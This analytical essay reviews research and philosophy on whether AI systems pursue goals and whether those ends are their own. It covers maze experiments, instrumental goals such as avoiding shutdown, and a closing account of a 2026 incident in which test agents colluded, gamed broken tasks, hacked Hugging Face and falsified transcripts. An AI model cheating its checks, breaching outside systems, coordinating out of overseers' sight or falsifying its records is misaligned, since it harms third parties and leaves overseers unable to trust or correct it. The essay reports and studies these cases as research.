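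### Looking inside the model

A player who goes the wrong way in a maze may have forgotten where the exit is, or may not be trying to reach it. To tell which, a researcher needs to know where the player believes the exit to be. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to find this out for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. They gave it text maps of grids 7 to 15 squares wide, ranging from no inner walls to a full maze, and asked it to walk to a goal one step at a time.

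In open grids, all the model's moves were the best available, but in full mazes only two thirds were. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time, so it could take a step that was useful only because it made a later one possible. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learnt from text about games that keys are worth having.

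They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to identify the contents of each grid square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time, and even in the largest grids it placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. They trained another probe to predict the model's coming moves. Using activity recorded just before the model began to reason, it got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time, rising to 66.5 per cent after the reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

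On average, 58 per cent of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the grid had matched the probe's map. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate map of the grid. The same distinction between goal and belief applies to Scheffler's cat, which behaves sensibly at an empty mousehole if it believes there is a mouse inside.

Arghal and colleagues have shown that something like a map is present in the model, but not yet that the model uses it to choose its moves. Overall, the probe's map predicted the moves slightly less well than the real grid did. When the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the model and the goal, the maps did better than the real grid, but this also lets more moves count as right. A map with random errors would also make some wrong moves count as right. And a probe can find information that the model never uses.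 To test whether the model uses the map, the researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the player was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at certain places in the text. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect.

### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

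Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They start with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Since the mouse can't get any cheese, all ways of moving are equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as a perfect search. They worry that any behaviour would then count as directed at cheese.

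MacDermott and colleagues can answer this, because they prove that a system always scores 0 for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard concede the proof in a footnote, but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in a grid without cheese, so all behaviours there are equally directed at the cheese. They are equal only in the sense that none of them gives any evidence of being directed at it. However, a mouse that is searching hard for cheese also scores 0, which is a real problem. The remedy is to put the mouse in a grid with cheese, much as Kenton and colleagues would, and see what it does.

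The next objection is that behaviour may not show how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or simply food. Rajcic and Søgaard even ask whether the legal rights to the cheese would satisfy it. As with the thermostat, several goals fit the same behaviour, and experiments can rule out some of them. If the mouse runs just as fast to a peanut, it was not after cheese in particular. But each experiment excludes only some of the possible goals, and nobody can list them all. This matters in practice too. A researcher who had measured only the goal she gave the player would have missed the better description, which is that it always headed for the nearest part of its target.

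They also imagine two mice competing for the cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. If one mouse has settled habits, a researcher can avoid this problem by treating it as part of the other's surroundings. This doesn't work if both keep adapting to each other, as AI agents that work together may do. The objection limits where the measures apply, but it does not show that a lone mouse's score is a matter of opinion.

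Rajcic and Søgaard also oppose searching for goals inside a system, because a goal may take a different form in each system that has it and may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that looks only for something yellow may be looking for cheese. To test whether goals leave a recognisable trace, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks. They then trained other programs to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but these programs did no better than chance.

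This failure proves less than they suggest. A network's weights determine what it does, so the difference between the tasks must be in the weights, and anyone could usually find out which task a network had learnt by giving it examples to sort. The programs failed to extract that difference from the raw numbers. Sorting points into two groups is also very different from pursuing a goal. Arghal and colleagues had some success reading the activity of one running model rather than the weights of many. But the experiment is a good reason not to expect a detector trained on some systems to recognise the same goal in others.

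Rajcic and Søgaard's deepest objection goes back to Dennett. They argue that if having a goal just means that someone can usefully predict a system by supposing it has one, then a score describes how well the system fits the researcher's model, not a property of the system. Several interpretations can be equally good. They think the measures can still be useful, but want researchers to state the assumptions behind them and use them only where those assumptions fit. They recommend watching agents in realistic simulations to find out how goal-directed behaviour arises.

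The premise is right, but the conclusion is too strong. The distance to a town depends on where we measure from, but once we choose a starting point, the distance is fixed. Similarly, once a researcher has specified the possible goal, the choices and the surroundings, the mouse's 0.37 nats does not depend on her opinion. Dennett defended real patterns in this way. But the measures cannot determine which goals she should consider, so they cannot identify "the" goal of a system. Simulations have the same problem, because someone watching one still has to decide what the agents are trying to do.

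### What a high score leaves open

Suppose a coding agent almost always writes software that passes its tests. It would score highly for the goal of passing tests, and probably for the goal of writing working software too. A researcher can separate the two by putting a mistake in one of the tests, so that correct software fails it. If the agent then spoils correct code to pass the test, the goal of passing tests predicts its behaviour better. She can then predict what the agent will do in similar cases, including that it may find another way to pass if she blocks the first. However, MacDermott and colleagues warn that a goal that predicts behaviour well in one setting may predict it badly in another.

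A researcher can also investigate where the goal came from. If the agent stops trying to pass the tests when she asks for something else, the goal depended on her instruction. MacDermott and colleagues note that the utility function of an instruction-following system must depend on the instruction, since otherwise the system seems to have different goals at different times. If the agent keeps doing something nobody asked for, as GPT-OSS-20B did when it fetched a useless key, its training is the likely source. A high score for goal-directedness does not distinguish these cases, or show whether the goal is the agent's own or only its user's.

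## Could an AI system's ends be its own?

An AI agent can work steadily to pass its tests and still have no more purpose of its own than a torpedo. People build, train and instruct the agent, and several writers conclude that its ends can only be borrowed from those people. Some base this conclusion on where the agent's ends came from, and others on what kind of thing the agent is.

### A bed, an oak and a language model

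*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) applies Aristotle's contrast between nature and craft to advanced AI systems. The argument has three premises.

1. A natural thing, such as an oak, has ends of its own because the source of its characteristic changes lies within it.
2. An artefact, such as a bed, has no such source as an artefact, and gets its end from the people who make and use it.
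3. AI systems are artefacts, because programmers and engineers organise the silicon and electricity they depend on.

He concludes that an AI system's ends come from its design, training and deployment. He allows that such a system may modify itself, but thinks it does so within ends that people have imposed.

Fourie uses this account to explain instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. Acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown are the usual examples. Some instrumental goals are hypothetically necessary, as iron is for Aristotle's saw. If developers reward a system for carrying out long plans and then run it where computing power is scarce, getting more computing power may become necessary to the system's end, although nobody asked for that. Other instrumental goals arise by coincidence, as when a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to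 meet someone who owes him money. Fourie therefore thinks developers should manage instrumental goals, perhaps by limiting how far ahead a system plans, rather than expect to remove them like software bugs.

"Necessary" is often too strong a word here. A wooden saw will not cut steel, but an agent with less computing power may only take longer to finish. The comparison with the saw works best when no other means would achieve the end.

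The word "imposed" is harder to defend. An engineer, a company and a user may each give the same system a different end, and each of these ends belongs to somebody. But training can also leave a tendency that nobody chose, such as GPT-OSS-20B's habit of fetching a key when there was no door to open. Fourie can call this an accident. However, if an agent kept returning to such a result and got around obstacles to reach it, we would have the same evidence for this goal as for the ends people gave it, and the agent would not have borrowed it from anyone.

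### Sheepdogs and violinists

Hegel's followers can reach a similar conclusion from his account of life. *What Hegel Has to Teach Us About AI* (Blog of the APA, 2023) explains that, for Hegel, intelligence first arises in nature with living things, whose purposes do not depend on a designer. A New Statesman article (2023), discussing the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rather than Hegel, describes an AI system's objectives as "always derived from and dependent on the ends of their programmers". If this is right, and an end is a thing's own only when it does not derive from someone else's, then no AI system has an end of its own.

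Hegel's argument about the farmer's plough shows at most that someone must have ends of their own. It leaves open whether something given its purpose by others could come to have purposes of its own.

An end can derive from someone else's purposes and become one's own. Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep because herding was useful to them. A collie circling a group of children in a garden is no use to any shepherd, but the urge to herd is surely the dog's own. People can also adopt ends from one another. A girl may learn the violin because her father wants a musician in the family, and still be playing thirty years later, after his death, because she loves it.

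A Hegelian can reply that the dog and the girl were already alive. The breeders changed an animal that had needs, and the father taught a child who liked some things and disliked others. Developers start training a language model from random numbers, which have no needs, likes or dislikes. This distinguishes training from teaching, but not from evolution, which also started with matter that had no ends and produced creatures that have them.

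Developers choose what to reward in training, whereas nobody directs evolution. But breeders also chose which dogs to breed, and a collie's urge to herd is still its own. The argument that an AI system's ends are not its own because of where they came from therefore needs a further premise, that only living things can have ends of their own.

### Jaeger's three differences

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) defends that premise with arguments from biology. He thinks organisms differ from algorithms in three ways, and that these differences make "AI agent" a misleading name.

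First, organisms manufacture themselves. Jaeger considers staying alive a cell's primary goal, one that nobody gave it. An algorithm does nothing to stay in existence. Its owner can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting how well it works.

The second is embodiment. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. DNA specifies the enzymes that copy and read DNA, and those enzymes must fold into shape, under conditions the whole cell maintains, before they can work.

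The third difference is based on the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, someone has defined every possible problem in advance. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, so an organism must first work out what matters to it. Jaeger thinks no algorithm can do this in general, because its search for what is relevant would already need instructions on where to look.

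This last argument is the least convincing. A coding agent given a vague bug report also has to work out which of several thousand files matter. Jaeger can answer that everything reaches the agent in formats that people fixed beforehand. But a bacterium also has a fixed set of receptors, and he says it copes because evolution gave it ways to tell food from poison. He would need to explain why training could not give an agent something similar.

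He predicted from the separation of software and hardware that, for the foreseeable future, algorithms would depend on people to mediate their effects on the world. Agents that edit files and run code already make this doubtful. But even if the prediction fails, that does not show that an agent's ends are its own, since a torpedo also affects the world without further help. The separation still matters to ownership, because a company can run one language model on a thousand machines at once, and it is unclear whether an end would then have one owner or a thousand.

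Most of Jaeger's case depends on self-manufacture. He accepts that programs can imitate it, and mentions computer models that rewrite their own rules. But he thinks such a simulation would still lack an organism's direct connection with the physical world. For example, a simulated cell can run out of simulated sugar without anything in the computer starving.

### Is self-maintenance necessary?

A system can maintain itself and still pursue ends that are not its own. A thermostat that made itself a new metal strip whenever the old one cracked would maintain itself to some extent, but keeping the room at 20 degrees would be no more its own end than it is for an ordinary thermostat. The dial would still set the temperature, and a warm room would not help the thermostat make strips.

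The ends that matter most to people may also have little to do with staying alive. A dying woman might spend her last months finishing a history of her village. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by organisms as benefiting their relatives or others of their species, but few people will think that is why she writes. His better answer is that nothing could matter to her if she were not alive. Self-maintenance would then be a condition of having ends, but not the purpose of all of them.

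He still has to say why being alive is a condition for having ends. If the reason is that only living things can feel, then bacteria may have no ends either, since they may not feel anything. If the reason is the one organisational theorists give, that a living thing can succeed or fail by a standard of its own, then a non-living system with such a standard would be a counterexample.

### Goals that a system revises

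*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* (2026) proposes that engineers can build such systems. It defines "synthetic teleology" as the engineered capacity to represent, pursue and revise goals by repeated self-evaluation. The main equation describes how one goal replaces another:

$$G_{t+1} = f(G_t, S_t, \Delta_t, E_t).$$

*G<sub>t</sub>* is the system's goal at time *t*, *S<sub>t</sub>* is the situation as the system represents it, and Δ<sub>t</sub> is the system's estimate of how far the situation falls short of the goal. *E<sub>t</sub>* contains constraints such as safety rules, budgets and users' preferences. *f* is the rule for revising the goal.

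The paper's example is an agent that sets out to survey research on AI agents in finance. It searches the databases, finds very little and judges that it cannot produce the survey it planned, so it changes its goal to a survey of AI agents in general with a section on finance. On this proposal, a goal is the system's own if the system itself uses feedback to decide whether to keep, change or abandon it, without a direct command.

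A thermostat that lowers its own setting whenever gas becomes expensive would partly meet this definition, but we would still say that it was saving its owner's money. Similarly, the survey agent changed its topic to give the user something useful in the time allowed, so it may have revised a means and left the user's end unchanged. Somebody else also wrote the rule it follows when revising. People do not choose their first standards for judging their goals either, so the agent is like an infant in this respect, but that likeness gives no positive reason to say that the goal is the agent's own.

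The proposal also needs to distinguish revising a goal from giving up on it. A system can always reduce the gap between its goal and its situation by adopting a goal it has already reached. The survey agent could make a blank page its goal, but the blank page would still be a failure because the user wanted a survey. One of the proposed measures of purposiveness counts revisions as coherent when they reduce the gap, so it would reward this revision unless the constraints in *E<sub>t</sub>* forbade it.

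The disagreement with Jaeger is mainly about whether regulating a goal is enough to make it the system's own. He grants that an algorithm can select among tasks without direct human intervention, and the proposal includes no claim that its systems are conscious or alive.

### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Even if an AI system's ends came entirely from people, they might still be closely joined to its means. In The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* (2026), Peli Grietzer argues that rational people do not direct their actions at final goals, and that AI systems should not either. People instead act within practices, he says, such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice, in his sense, is a network of actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions, and this network develops and promotes itself. An action belongs to a practice roughly as a note belongs to a melody. Grietzer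 summarizes this way of acting as "promote x x-ingly".

Grietzer's main example is mathematics, as the mathematician Terence Tao describes it. Tao lists many qualities that mathematical work can have, including elegance, rigour and clarity. But he thinks the best work also builds on earlier achievements and leads to more good mathematics, often of quite different kinds. A mathematician who proves an important theorem does excellent mathematics and makes more of it possible. Grietzer sees no natural way to divide her aims into something she wants for itself and a means of getting it.

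This works only if the actions that are best as mathematics are also roughly the best at bringing about good mathematics later. Grietzer admits that the match is not exact. If a billionaire promised 100 billion dollars to mathematical research on condition that a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, the long division would help mathematics more than any theorem, but it would not be excellent mathematics.

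In mathematics, means and end are joined more as they are in an organism than in an omelette, because today's proofs help produce the mathematicians and methods behind tomorrow's. But the practice could have this unity even if it belonged entirely to people. An AI system might contribute proofs as a hired violinist contributes to a symphony, so the unity would not settle whether the end was the system's own.

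### Why Grietzer thinks this would be safer

Suppose developers want an AI system to be honest with them. If they give it the goal of maximising its honesty over its lifetime, it has a reason to deceive them now if that would stop them from making it less honest later. If they give it a rule against lying, it may find ways around it. Grietzer wants it to promote honesty honestly, which means trying to become more honest and helping others do so, but without scheming.

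He sketches a way for such an agent to choose. The value of an act *a* is the sum of two scores:

$$U(a) = u(a) + v(a).$$

Here *u* measures how honest the act is, and *v* measures how honest the agent can expect its later acts to be if it does *a*. Both scores have an upper limit, but the limit on *v* is lower. Suppose *u* goes up to 10 and *v* up to 3. A lie that secured perfect honesty afterwards would score 0 + 3 = 3, and a frank answer might score 9 + 1 = 10. A slightly less frank answer that did much more for the agent's future honesty could score 8 + 3 = 11, and the agent would prefer it. Expected future honesty can therefore decide between acts that are nearly equally honest, but it cannot justify a large dishonesty as long as a much more honest act is available.

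Grietzer also thinks that such agents would keep their values more reliably. He compares an agent that maximises an outcome to a democratic government that sets up a secret police to find enemies of democracy and pays it more whenever it reports one. The police may grow until they corrupt the government they were meant to protect. A government that promotes democracy only by democratic means holds its police to the same standard as itself. Likewise, if an AI system promoted kindness kindly, each of its parts would have to work kindly too. The idea is attractive, but it depends on developers being able to train a standard into every part of a system, which Grietzer supports with an argument but not an experiment.

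### Does it differ from maximising?

MacDermott and colleagues found, when they tried to measure goals, that we can describe any consistent behaviour as maximising something. Grietzer concedes this, and his own rule for honesty adds up two quantities and chooses the largest total. He answers that the usual maximising agent cares how the world turns out and very little about whether it performed a particular act itself, while his honest agent cares a great deal about whether it lied. This is a good answer because the two agents would behave differently when a lie would lead to more honesty later, however we describe them mathematically.

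It is harder to say where a practice stops. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is still doing mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines, and whether an AI mathematician would be doing mathematics if it took over the Earth's resources for computing. He thinks practices have natural boundaries that would exclude the takeover, but admits that the matter is complicated, because most practices need outside support, such as someone to build the offices, and a helper devoted to one practice might damage everything else. He imagines an AI therapist on Mars that uses up the Earth to improve its work with one couple. He proposes adding virtues that apply to everything an agent does, such as kindness and honesty. People's safety then depends mostly on those virtues, and mathematics serves mainly as a model for them.

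Someone also has to decide what counts as kind. In an appendix, Grietzer suggests training a system with rewards from a second model that rates how kind each action is. Human experts would check whether later versions of the rating model captured kindness better. The standard would come from outside the system, as Fourie would expect. Children also learn kindness from other people's approval and correction, so an outside standard alone is no objection. The more serious worry is that the system might learn to seek high ratings and treat kindness as one way to get them. Its means and end would then be separate, and nobody could detect this separation from its behaviour as long as kind acts earned the best ratings.

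### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

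The trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible because of unnoticed mistakes in the test. These agents looked for a way to pass anyway, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers and would fail them for cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI had earlier said that the agents did it to steal the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

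The best evidence for the later account is that the agents could already produce the answers, so stealing them would have gained them little. The investigators also had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote as they reasoned, but these are weaker evidence of motive. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed if it had lied. Hjalmar Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, which adds that OpenAI set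 the terms of the investigation.

As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to defeat. Like Scheffler's cat at the empty mousehole, the agents seem to have been pursuing a goal by acting on a false belief. Most of this behaviour best fits the goal of getting a passing score, with information about the scorer as a means to it. It fits the goal of solving the tasks less well, although some agents did work together on genuine solutions.

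The idea that each agent wanted to pass does not explain everything either. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments meant to get information for the rest. Mother Jones describes one that wrote "We should obey collective", delayed, and then apparently let others persuade it to try an experiment that would make it fail. Some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had less to lose. They may still have been trying to get the group a pass, or following a pattern of teamwork learnt in training. None of this behaviour requires an urge to survive, as Jaeger would expect. But the attack fits badly with his prediction that algorithms would need people to mediate their effects on the world.

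Fourie's account explains the cheating well. An agent can pass an impossible test only by cheating, and the broken tasks and the mistaken belief about the scorer are the coincidences. But the cheating was necessary only for passing. An agent could instead have attempted the task honestly and reported that it could not be done. A passage quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the report describes one agent that refused to take part after reasoning that another agent's actions were malicious.

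The case is awkward for Grietzer because the agents' cooperation looked rather like a practice. They built on one another's results, assigned work and developed rules for stopping or vetoing a project, and work that was good by the standards of the activity made more such work possible. An agent devoted to promoting hacking by excellent hacking would have had little reason to hold back. Grietzer accepts that bad practices can also promote themselves, and would say that these agents lacked honesty and respect for others. That is surely right, but it means the unity of means and end did not make the activity safe.

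Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, so it did not serve the company's purposes as a torpedo's course serves the people who launch it. That does not show that the end was the agents' own. They may have got the aim of passing the test from its instructions, or training may have rewarded high scores so often that they pursued one by almost any means. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent researchers to be allowed to run the models and analyse their training data, so that they can examine how such motives arise.
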